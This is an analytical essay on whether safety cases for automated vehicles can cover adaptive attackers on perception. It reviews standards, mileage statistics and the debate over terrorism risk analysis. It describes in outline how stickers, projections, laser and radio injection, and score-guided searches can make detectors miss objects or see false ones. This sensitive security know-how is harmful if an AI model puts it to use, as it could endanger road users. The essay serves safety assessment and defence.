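# Whether acceptable-risk safety arguments can hold against adaptive attackers on vehicle perception

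## Safety cases, residual risk and attacks on what a vehicle perceives

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of automated vehicles write one to persuade an independent assessor, and increasingly a regulator, that a car with no human driver may go on the road. In it, the developer judges that the residual risk, the risk that remains after applying all safety measures, is small enough to accept.

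Most of the hazards behind that judgement are unintentional, such as worn components, rain, or a child running out between parked cars. In a perception attack, someone deliberately changes the scene, or the signals reaching a sensor, so that the vehicle misjudges its surroundings. The attacker might put a sticker on a stop sign, or fire laser pulses that make the vehicle detect an obstacle in an empty lane. The usual argument about residual risk was built for unintentional hazards, and it is doubtful how much of it carries over to an attacker who chooses the moment and the method.

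This doubt matters in practice because safety cases are becoming a legal requirement. In June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft behind them requires manufacturers to submit a valid safety case, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), stressed that the draft relies on this kind of argument and sets no single pass-or-fail performance figure. A companion text, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July 2026, and the text fails if more than a fifth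 of the contracting parties object.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases are older than automated driving. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces them to British rules of the 1980s on major hazards at chemical sites. Most practitioners would recognise its description of a safety case as claims about the system, evidence (analyses, inspections, test results) and reasoning that connects the two. The top claim in the framework's template is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. The developer splits that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

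For example, one sub-claim might be that the vehicle detects a pedestrian early enough to stop. Separate claims for daylight, darkness and rain support it, and the results of track tests, simulations and recorded drives support those. This reasoning assumes that the test scenes resemble the scenes the vehicle will meet, so that performance in one predicts performance in the other. A perception attack targets this assumption. The attacker can arrange a scene unlike any in the test set without changing the vehicle or its test results.

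Arguments of this sort are inductive, so true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A premise that was true at approval can also become false later. Wagner and Carlan therefore want a "live" safety case, with a measurable indicator attached to each claim. Lagging indicators count deaths, other crashes, traffic violations and near hits on the road. Leading indicators, such as the perception failure rate, are available earlier, from simulation and road testing. If an indicator shows that a claim no longer holds, the operator may have to ground the fleet while engineers look for the cause.

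They acknowledge that on the day of launch there is too little road data to give much confidence in the lagging indicators. They therefore base the launch decision on validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and safety culture taken together, without demanding conclusive proof that the developer has met the risk target. This seems reasonable for hazards that occur at a fairly steady rate, since every further million miles adds evidence. It is much less clear what evidence those miles add about an attacker who has not yet tried.

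An acceptance criterion is the rule or number that decides whether residual risk is small enough. It may be qualitative or a figure such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, which Wagner and Carlan cite as an example from ISO 21448. They add that what counts as "unreasonable" risk depends on the organisation's appetite for risk. General rules meant to limit that appetite include ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the French GAMAB rule (at least as safe overall as the system it replaces) and positive risk balance (less harm overall than human driving).

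### What the standards cover, and where an attack falls

Five documents cover different parts of the problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a fault in a brake controller. It does not address how well the electronics perform when they work as designed, a limit made explicit in the scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft of one of its parts. ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that performance, covering cases where nothing has broken but the specification had a gap or the sensors and algorithms were not good enough for the situation. ISO/SAE 21434, published as ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning. UNECE's *UN Regulation No.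 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model. UL 4600, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers the safety case and gives developers long lists of points to consider. Its scope includes physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but leaves the details of information security to a separate Security Plan.

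If a sticker on a stop sign makes a vehicle misread it, ISO 26262 does not apply, because no component has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 is meant for functions that depend on complex sensors and processing algorithms, and it covers perception software that is not good enough for the scene, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. A misreading caused by mud or old graffiti therefore falls under ISO 21448, while a developer can treat the same misreading as outside the standard's scope if someone caused it deliberately.

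Cybersecurity documents do not perfectly cover attacks on perception either. UNECE defines cyber security as the protection of vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A sticker on a road sign touches no such component. It arguably threatens a function, so a careful manufacturer would include it in the exhaustive risk assessment the regulation demands, but it could also be argued that an altered sign is not a cyber threat at all. Proposed guidance for the new automated-driving rules also leans towards electronics. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit among the incidents to report. Injected laser or radio signals are easier to classify as cyber threats because they enter the vehicle through a receiver.

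None of this is about to change. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, and the ballot on the new draft of Part 8 opened only on 14 October 2026. The next edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July, and the scope given in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) still excludes cybersecurity threats. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on that edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change of scope. Regulation 155 applies as amended by Supplement 3, in force since January 2025. The amendments that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists from spring 2026 cover topics such as vehicles built in several stages and intrusions through a fleet operator. UL 4600 is in its third edition, published in March 2023, which added autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous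 Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

Safety engineers and security engineers judge risk by different rules. A safety engineer asks how often a hazard leads to harm and how bad the harm is, and can compare the answer with a criterion in incidents per hour or deaths per mile. For security, ISO and SAE instead express risk in terms of impact and attack feasibility, a rating of how easily someone could carry out the attack. Their definition does not include how often anyone will try. Under Regulation 155, the approval authority must refuse a vehicle type if the manufacturer has not put proportionate mitigations in place. The authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a sample of the measures, chiefly those against risks rated high.

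ISO/SAE define a cybersecurity case as a structured argument that risks are "not unreasonable", and ISO 21448 similarly aims at the absence of unreasonable risk. But a cybersecurity rating such as "low feasibility, severe impact" cannot be added to a number of deaths per mile. A developer who totals up residual risk must either leave attacks out of the sum or convert the rating into a frequency, and neither standard's definition of risk provides a way to do that.

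Cybersecurity regulation and safety cases also differ in when they call for review. Under Regulation 155, the certificate for a manufacturer's cybersecurity management system lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must keep checking whether its protections still work against newly identified threats. Safety cases are also reviewed, but Wagner and Carlan tie those reviews primarily to safety-relevant changes in the system, and a new attack method can appear when the system has not changed.

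### From the sensor to the planned path

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it. A neural network draws boxes around the objects in camera images and gives each box a label ("pedestrian", "stop sign") and a confidence score. Lidar sends out laser pulses and uses their echoes to compute a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It resolves shapes poorly but measures speed well and copes with fog and rain. Most developers combine data from these sensors, a step called fusion. They can merge the raw data before the software looks for objects, or have the software list the objects in each sensor's data separately and then match the lists.

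The fused description goes to the planner, which predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. A controller turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Each stage treats the output of the previous one as correct, so if perception detects a wall that isn't there, a planner that is working correctly will still brake.

Attackers can interfere with a vehicle's perception in several ways without access to its computers. The simplest is to alter an object the camera will see. A printed patch or a few stickers, in a pattern computed to fool a neural network, can make the software mistake one sign for another, while a human driver sees a sign with stickers on it. Attackers can also project an image onto a surface, fire laser pulses into the lidar's receiver so that it registers points where there is no object, or transmit radio waves that corrupt the radar's measurements.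 These attacks typically make the vehicle detect an obstacle that isn't there and stop suddenly, which is dangerous on a motorway.

Making a real object disappear is usually worse than making a false one appear. A detection system discards candidates whose confidence score falls below a threshold, so an attacker only has to push the score of a pedestrian or parked lorry below it, or disturb the returning signals so that no recognisable shape remains. The planner then treats the road as clear. Sensor fusion should help, because radar may still detect what the camera misses. This depends on the sensors failing separately, however, and researchers have also built attacks on several sensors at once, including objects that mislead camera, lidar and radar together. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) catalogues these attacks with the rest of the field.

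An attack's outcome depends on what the attacker knows, can do and wants. A threat model states what is assumed about each. The attacker may know the exact neural network in the car, or only be able to watch how the car behaves. They may have only a home printer, or a laser that tracks a moving vehicle. An attacker who wants to stop one robotaxi as a prank needs less than one who wants to cause a collision at a chosen junction. A result that holds under one threat model may not hold under another that assumes a slightly more capable attacker, so a defence is hard to evaluate without a stated threat model.

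The hardest opponent is the adaptive attacker, who knows or learns the defence and designs the attack around it. Suppose a developer adds a filter that spots the garish, high-contrast patterns of known patches. The filter will do very well in tests that use a fixed set of old patches. An adaptive attacker, however, uses a copy of the filter to search for a new pattern that both fools the detector and passes the filter. Weather, by contrast, does not change in response to a manufacturer's defences.

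### What an assessor could check

To include such attackers, the safety case needs claims about them that an independent assessor can use. Four tests determine whether a claim is usable.

A safety case must make claims that evidence could refute. "The perception system is robust to adversarial patches" is too vague, because the developer can dismiss any successful patch as unusually strong. A more specific claim is "No printed patch of up to 30 by 30 centimetres on a stop sign makes the vehicle miss the sign in daylight", which a single counterexample would refute.

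That evidence must also be obtainable before deployment. A forecast of how many attacks a fleet will suffer in its first five years can be refuted only over those years, when the vehicles are already carrying passengers, so an assessor cannot use it to decide whether to sign off on deployment.

Competent assessors should reach similar verdicts from the same evidence. If one rates a lidar attack as easy because she has built the equipment, and another rates it as very hard because he has not, a regulator learns more about the assessors' experience than about the difficulty of the attack.

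Finally, the claim must state how long it holds, for example until a set date, until the next release of the perception software, or until someone publishes a named kind of attack. The patch claim above did well on refutation, but as worded it has no such limit.

A claim that passes all four can be assessed, but it may still be false. An assessor can try a thousand patches on the stop sign without success and still miss one that works.

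For comparison, an ordinary claim about random failures might cover a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 250 million miles. The operator's acceptance criterion is one death per 200 million miles. If the fleet meets it exactly, the expected number of deaths is 250 divided by 200, or 1.25 a year.

Deaths can refute the claim that this fleet meets its criterion, assessors will mostly count them the same way, and the operator can name the year and software release the claim covers. But evidence is hard to get before deployment, for the reason Wagner and Carlan give, and it accumulates slowly afterwards. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the standard Poisson formula gives a fleet exactly on the criterion a probability of e<sup>−1.25</sup>, about 29 percent, of having no deaths in a year, and about 13 percent of having three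 or more. A year with no deaths is therefore weak evidence for the claim, and a year with three is weak evidence against it.

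## Why a low failure rate per mile says little about a chosen input

The death rate in the robotaxi example is an average over ordinary driving. Call whatever the vehicle faces at one moment a scene: the road, the objects on it, the light and the signals reaching the sensors. Let X be a random scene from normal driving, and let B be the set of scenes that the system gets wrong badly enough to fail. The failure probability per scene is

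p = P(X ∈ B),

and multiplying p by the number of scenes in a mile gives the failure rate per mile. A small p can mean that there are few bad scenes, or that there are many which hardly ever turn up on the road. The figure alone does not distinguish between these.

Safety arguments usually also rely on average harm. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, define risk as the expected harm per unit of distance or time, and the acceptance criterion as an upper limit on that risk. In their example, a vehicle on a straight road must stop for stationary obstacles. The expected number of collisions is the expected number of obstacles times the probability of hitting a randomly picked one. If there is fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, and the vehicle fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000, it averages less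 than one collision per 100,000 km.

### What test miles can establish

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability F of failing in each mile, independently of the other miles. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−nF</sup>. If F were larger than 3/n, the probability of no failures would be below e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 percent. After n miles without a failure, 3/n is therefore an approximate 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a million miles without a failure, the bound is about three failures per million miles.

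Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive enormous distances to demonstrate a low death rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated these distances in *Driving to safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same cars. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone.

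By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is nearly the RAND figure, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. The evidence is strong for more common outcomes. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 3 instead of 58. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research institute IIHS, reports a 68 percent lower rate of crash involvement than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

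Statisticians can also reduce the mileage needed by combining road tests with evidence from design and verification, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes. But they are still estimating p, and they still need an assumption about where the scenes come from. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) explicitly assume that each decision by the software is an independent draw from a stable operational profile, meaning a fixed mix of driving situations. They concede that independence holds at best approximately, because one moment of driving resembles the next. An attacker violates the assumption of a stable profile by adding scenes that were not in the mix.

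### A perception safety case built on random scenes

The same assumption supports one of the more detailed published safety cases for perception. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) aimed to connect a crash target for the whole vehicle with test results for a single perception component. Their top claim is an upper bound on the probability that a crash caused by misperception occurs at a randomly chosen moment of driving within the operational design domain. They divide this probability among hazards and, for each one, multiply three factors: how often the dangerous situation arises, how often perception then fails in a harmful way, and how often such a failure ends in a crash. A separate term covers hazards the analysis missed.

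Salay and colleagues' case study concerns a stopped car ahead and a lidar detector, which they tested on recordings of summer daytime driving around Karlsruhe, Germany. The detector processes ten frames a second, and the tracking software drops a car only after nine missed frames in a row. Five more missed frames then interrupt the braking for long enough to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. They measured how often the detector missed the car in a single frame, took the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval, and used the binomial formula to calculate the probability of 14 or more misses.

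| Type of scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper end of interval | Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |

Weighting the two rows by how common such scenes are gives a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues assume that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every junction, 500 metres apart, so that about 0.0022 of all moments, each a tenth of a second long, end such an approach. They also assume, pessimistically, that every harmful failure leads to a crash. Multiplying the two figures gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> crashes per moment, or roughly one crash every 5,000 km. The calculation demonstrates the method with cautious inputs and only one hazard, so it is not the safety record of a real car.

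The bound holds only if the test frames are a representative sample of the frames the vehicle will meet in that situation. The binomial formula is also valid only if misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues point out that this fails for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector missed each car in ordinary scenes either in every frame or in none, the probability of a harmful failure could be as high as 6.7 percent, nearly 6,000 times the figure in the table.

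Vaicenavicius and colleagues more carefully assume the worst possible dependence between frames instead of independence, but their obstacle is still picked at random. Suppose an attacker parks a car altered to keep the detector from recognising it. The miss rate for this car may be close to 100 percent in every frame, whatever it is for cars in general. The attacker also makes sure that the dangerous situation arises. When a vehicle approaches the parked car, the two factors that Salay and colleagues put at 0.0001 and 0.0022 are then both close to 1, and they had already set the third to 1, so the vehicle would crash even if all their measurements were correct.

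### From an average to a maximum

Let h(x) be 1 if the system fails on scene x and 0 otherwise. The average of h over normal driving is p. An attacker is not limited to normal driving but can stage only the scenes in some set A. Safety against this attacker depends on the maximum of h over A, which is 1 if the system fails on any scene in A and 0 otherwise.

Over the same set of scenes, the average failure rate cannot exceed the maximum, so a developer who proved that no scene fails would also have proved that p is zero. Certified defences attempt such proofs within stated limits. But a low p does not show that every scene is safe. If p is above zero, some scenes cause failures, and the attacker may be able to stage one. Even a p of exactly zero would not rule out a successful attack, because A can include scenes that never occur in normal driving, such as a stop sign with a computed pattern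 of stickers. Millions of miles without such a sign are no evidence about how the vehicle would react to it.

If an attacker has only partial control and can make any scene at most M times as frequent as in normal driving, the failure probability is at most M × p, where p is the failure probability in normal driving. A low p is then useful as long as M is modest. But if an attacker can reliably stage a failure-causing scene that normally comes up once in 10 billion, M is at least 10 billion, so the bound is at least 1 and gives no assurance.

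At 10 scenes a mile, the hypothetical robotaxi fleet encounters 2.5 billion scenes in its 250 million miles a year. If one scene in 10 billion causes a failure, the fleet has 0.25 failures a year, or one every four years. Even if each failure killed someone, the operator would be well within its criterion of 1.25 deaths a year. Demonstrating this failure rate by the rule of three would take 30 billion scenes without a failure, which is 12 years of driving for the whole fleet.

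Suppose the operator has done all of that, and an attacker then learns of one bad scene and stages it 100 times. The result is up to 100 failures, as many as normal driving would produce in 400 years. It may be fewer, since the wrong light or a different approach speed could spoil the effect. But if only one attempt in ten works, there are still 10 failures, or 40 years' worth. The operator's estimate of p remains correct for normal driving throughout. (Whether anyone would do this is a separate question, and p does not answer it either.)

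### Harmful errors that look ordinary

A monitor that rejects improbable perception outputs may still let dangerous ones through, as an experiment at the driving-software company Five AI suggests. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for perception errors that were individually unremarkable but made the vehicle crash.

The researchers first trained a statistical model of the errors that a leading camera-and-lidar detector makes on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The model can generate typical errors and estimate how likely a given error is. The researchers then set up two planners in a driving simulator, with five scenarios between them, including overtaking, turning at a junction and following another car. They adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario produced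 no collision. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. The rate could be even higher here, because they chose the settings to get that result.

The search program first deleted one vehicle from the planner's detections for the whole run and checked whether this caused a collision. If it did, the program used binary search to find the shortest disappearance that still caused one. It then made small random changes, restoring some detections and slightly shifting the position or heading of others. It kept a change only if the perception score improved and the car still crashed.

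The search found collisions in all five scenarios. Most of the errors scored above the 99th percentile of the detector's normal results on standard measures of perception quality, so perception was unusually good by those measures. They were also likely under the error model, with values between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those on held-out recordings. In one left turn, the planner crashed the vehicle after one missed detection among 389 correct ones, with an average position error of 6 centimetres.

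Errors that the model rated as likely caused crashes even though 100 random samples had not. This can happen because the rating is a density, like the height of a curve, and probability is the area under the curve. A very narrow region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. Sadeghi and colleagues found signs of this when they added random disturbances to the harmful errors. The share that still caused collisions fell quickly, while perception quality stayed high for longer, so the harmful errors were relatively isolated among harmless ones. The researchers could not calculate the total probability of such errors, so they could not say whether it was above or below any safety threshold.

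So an error can be harmful even if the model doesn't rate it as unlikely, and a filter for unlikely errors would let many of these through. The experiment does not show that an attacker could cause these errors on a road, because the researchers fed them directly to the planner. Someone with stickers or a laser would have to produce them through the sensors at the right time, which would be harder because the errors are isolated. The other vehicles in the simulation also followed fixed paths, although the researchers saw little difference when they let those vehicles react.

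### Whether rare scenes are hard to find

Defenders of mileage evidence can reasonably reply that random testing limits how common bad scenes can be, even if it doesn't rule them out, and that rare scenes are hard to find. If one scene in 10 billion is bad, an attacker who tries scenes at random needs 10 billion attempts on average, which is too many to stage on a public road.

This holds for an attacker who guesses, but most attackers do not have to guess. If a lock has ten dials of ten digits each, only one code in 10 billion opens it, and someone guessing at random has almost no chance. But if the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, they can set the dials one at a time and need at most 100 tries. The proportion of correct codes no longer determines how long the search takes, even though it has not changed.

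A detector's confidence score can guide an attacker's search. An attacker with a copy of the detector alters a pattern slightly, keeps the alteration if the score for "stop sign" falls, and repeats. The search by Sadeghi and colleagues used only the result of each simulated run, without access to the planner's internal workings. It started from a gross error, a vehicle missing altogether, and worked back towards errors that looked ordinary. The rarity of harmful errors among the ordinary ones mattered little because the program did not have to find one by chance.

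Developers rely on the same fact in their own testing. Salako and Muhammad mention importance sampling among the methods that speed up exposure to rare, safety-critical scenarios. A tester using it generates dangerous scenes more often than they occur in normal driving, then corrects the estimate for the difference. The correction recovers the average p for normal driving, which an attacker doesn't need because they want only the dangerous scenes.

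The rarity of failures is a real obstacle to an attacker who gets no useful feedback. Someone who has neither the software nor a similar model, and can only watch whether passing cars brake, may learn very little from each attempt. But this depends on what the attacker can observe and practise on, and a failure rate per mile measures neither. To argue that bad scenes are hard to find, a developer has to show how long skilled people searched for them, what methods they used, and what access they had to the system.

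## Whether an attacker's decision can be given a probability

A developer who accepts that a failure rate per mile does not cover attacks might calculate the risk of attack separately and add it to the total. Risk analysts have a formula for this:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success given an attack × consequence of success.

They call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Suppose the hypothetical robotaxi fleet has a 10 percent chance each year of an attack on its perception, that the attack has a 50 percent chance of working, and that it kills two people if it works. The risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 deaths a year. The operator can add this to the deaths expected from ordinary failures and compare the sum with the criterion of 1.25. The formula would thus provide a way to convert security risk into a frequency, which the automotive standards lack.

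Most of the argument about this formula took place in counterterrorism, where the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for nuclear reactors and similar systems. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the practice in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* and considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist and an engineered system. An engineer unsure when a pump will fail and an intelligence analyst unsure whether a group will attack can both express their uncertainty as a number and revise it when they learn more.

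### Attackers who react to the estimate

Unlike a pump, an attacker can read the risk assessment and act on it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues from small invented examples in which the attacker follows a decision rule that the formula leaves out.

In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and picks the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. A new ranking would not help, because the attacker would again pick whichever attack came third.

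A ranking of attacks can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the attacker has little idea what will work and attempts whatever the defender's experts rank as most likely to succeed. The experts' top-ranked attack is then always the one that happens. A random ranking would be just as accurate if the attacker followed it, so the experts' accuracy is no evidence that they know anything about the attacker.

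Both examples assume that the attacker has seen the developer's analysis. They are weaker if the developer keeps it confidential, although an attacker may still be able to guess the developer's priorities from the vehicle's defences.

Confidentiality does not protect against a patient attacker, who strikes only on a day when the chance of success is above some threshold. Suppose the chance of fooling a car at a certain junction varies evenly between 0 and 100 percent from day to day, depending on light, weather and traffic. An attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time, while one who waits for a chance of at least 90 percent succeeds 95 percent of the time, after an average wait of ten days. A developer who tests on random days will measure a vulnerability of 50 percent, which is correct only for an attacker who also strikes on random days. The formula uses the probability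 of success "given an attack", but that probability depends on how the attacker chooses the day.

### Attackers who do research first

Brown and Cox's main example also holds if the defender's analysis stays secret. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on an unguarded target kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which reduces deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which reduces deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed.

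On these figures the attacker should choose B. A conventional analysis therefore assigns a probability of 1 to the attacker choosing B, and the whole budget goes to guarding B. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, in which case the attacker goes ahead with it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, so the probability of a successful attack on A is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Guarding only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives, while guarding both lightly saves (0.6 + 0.12) × 800,000 = 576,000.

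The light guard here prevents 80 percent of the deaths. If it prevented less than 75 percent, guarding only B would be better even against this attacker.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both attacks, chooses A if both would work, and stays at home if neither would. Their figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can research | Guard A only | Guard B only | Guard both lightly |
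|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both attacks | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probabilities of attack on A and B are 0 and 1 in the top row, 0.4 and 0.6 in the middle row, and 0.3 and 0.42 in the bottom row. All three pairs are consistent with what the defender knows. Brown and Cox consider the risk lowest in the bottom row, because only there might no attack happen at all. The bottom row does have the fewest expected attacks, but not the fewest expected deaths. With no guards anywhere, an attacker who can research both attacks strikes less often than one who can research neither, but the expected death toll is 720,000 rather than 600,000.

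A vehicle developer faces a similar choice between hardening the cameras and hardening the lidar. If tests show that printed patches fool the cameras more often than lasers fool the lidar, the conventional analysis favours spending the whole budget on the cameras. But an attacker can try patches on a copy of the detector and turn to the lidar if none works. To divide the budget sensibly, the developer needs to know what attackers can test in private and how well each defence works when only partly funded.

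The formula still gives the correct probability of a successful attack in this example if the analyst enters the right numbers. An attacker who has checked that B will work always succeeds with it, so the vulnerability to B, given an attack, is 1, and the total probability is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. An analyst who instead enters the 60 percent chance known before the attacker checks gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, which is a third too low. A vehicle developer could easily make this mistake by using a success rate from its own tests, because real attackers can discard the patches that fail.

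Success rates from past attacks can also mislead, because they depend on who made the attempts. Brown and Cox imagine records in which attack A succeeded in 505 of 1,100 attempts (46 percent) and attack B in 110 of 1,011 (11 percent). Elite attackers had made 1,000 of the attempts at A but only 11 of those at B. They succeeded 50 percent of the time with A and 10 times out of 11 with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. B is therefore easier for both groups. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, but if that pushed attackers towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

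### The dispute over bioterrorism estimates

The dispute had begun a few years earlier, over a 2006 DHS assessment of biological threats. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that divides a scenario into steps and gives each step a probability that depends on the steps before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the whole scenario.

A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008. The committee's chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* objected that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The probability that terrorists would choose an attack did not depend on how much damage it would do. The committee wanted these probabilities to be derived from a model of the terrorists' goals, and it advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS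 had corrected it.

In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) denied ignoring the terrorists' intelligence. It said the analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' aims and decision-making, so their estimates already took these into account. DHS added that experts disagreed about the method and that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its priorities. Some of the people on each side were the same as in the later dispute. Brown sat on the committee, and Bennett, one of Ezell's co-authors, managed the DHS assessment.

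Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, gave much the same answer to Brown and Cox. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know, and complained that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work on real problems. In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that analysts cannot account for things that terrorists know and analysts don't. They also pointed out that even a small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

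The two sides also disagreed about forecasting. Brown and Cox had cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to argue that expert forecasts of political and military decisions tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell and Collins pointed to a crisis-warning system from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that was required to be 80 percent accurate. Brown and Cox answered with an evaluation of that system, in which simple models came close to the target mainly by predicting that whatever was happening would continue. A model that relies only on the recent past misses every new outbreak of conflict, and it would also miss the first serious attack on a robotaxi fleet.

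The two sides disagree about less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to the two attacks once they know what the attacker can research, and they accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn. So an attacker's decision can have a probability, at least in principle. But they deny that defenders usually know enough about an attacker to estimate it correctly. Ezell and Collins also have a point, since a counterexample to one method does not show that another works better.

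### Models that work out the attacker's choice

The National Research Council committee suggested several replacements. Its chair, Parnell, proposed turning the event tree into a decision tree, in which the terrorist's steps are no longer random but chosen to maximise expected damage. Brown and two colleagues proposed a defender–attacker–defender model with three stages. The defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever resources are in place. The best investment is the defence d that achieves

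min<sub>d</sub> max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>m</sub> [D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)],

where D(d, a) is the expected damage from attack a against defence d, and M(d, a, m) is the reduction achieved by the response m.

In the two-target example, the guards already include any response. Suppose the attacker cannot do research but can see the guards and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender guards only B, the attacker chooses A, and the expected death toll is 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000. If the defender guards only A, the attacker chooses B, and the expected toll is 600,000. If both targets have a light guard, the attacker still chooses B, but the expected toll is only 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000. The defender should therefore guard both, whichever attack is more likely.

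The model instead needs the expected damage for every pair of defence and attack, the effect of every response, the budgets and technical limits of both sides, and the attacker's aim. Modellers usually assume that the attacker wants to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise. DHS considered this unrealistic because terrorists would hardly know which choices led to the worst outcome. Even the US government, after a decade of work on consequence models, could not always predict what a biological attack would do. The National Research Council reasonably answered that an attacker with a different aim does less damage, so the assumption is conservative. This holds if the damage estimates are right and the list of attacks is complete. But preparing for a perfect attacker may mean spending money on defences against attacks that no real group could carry out.

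The bigger problem for a safety case is that the model assumes an attack takes place. Parnell's decision tree explicitly leaves out the steps for how often groups attack. The model therefore gives damage per attack, which a developer cannot add to deaths per year.

Adversarial risk analysis produces a probability of attack. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua object that standard game theory assumes opponents know each other's aims and beliefs, although terrorists and governments try to conceal them. Their method advises only the defender, who describes her uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs with probability distributions. A computer draws a set of values from these distributions and calculates which option would look best to the attacker. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of runs in which an option is best is the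 probability that the attacker will choose it.

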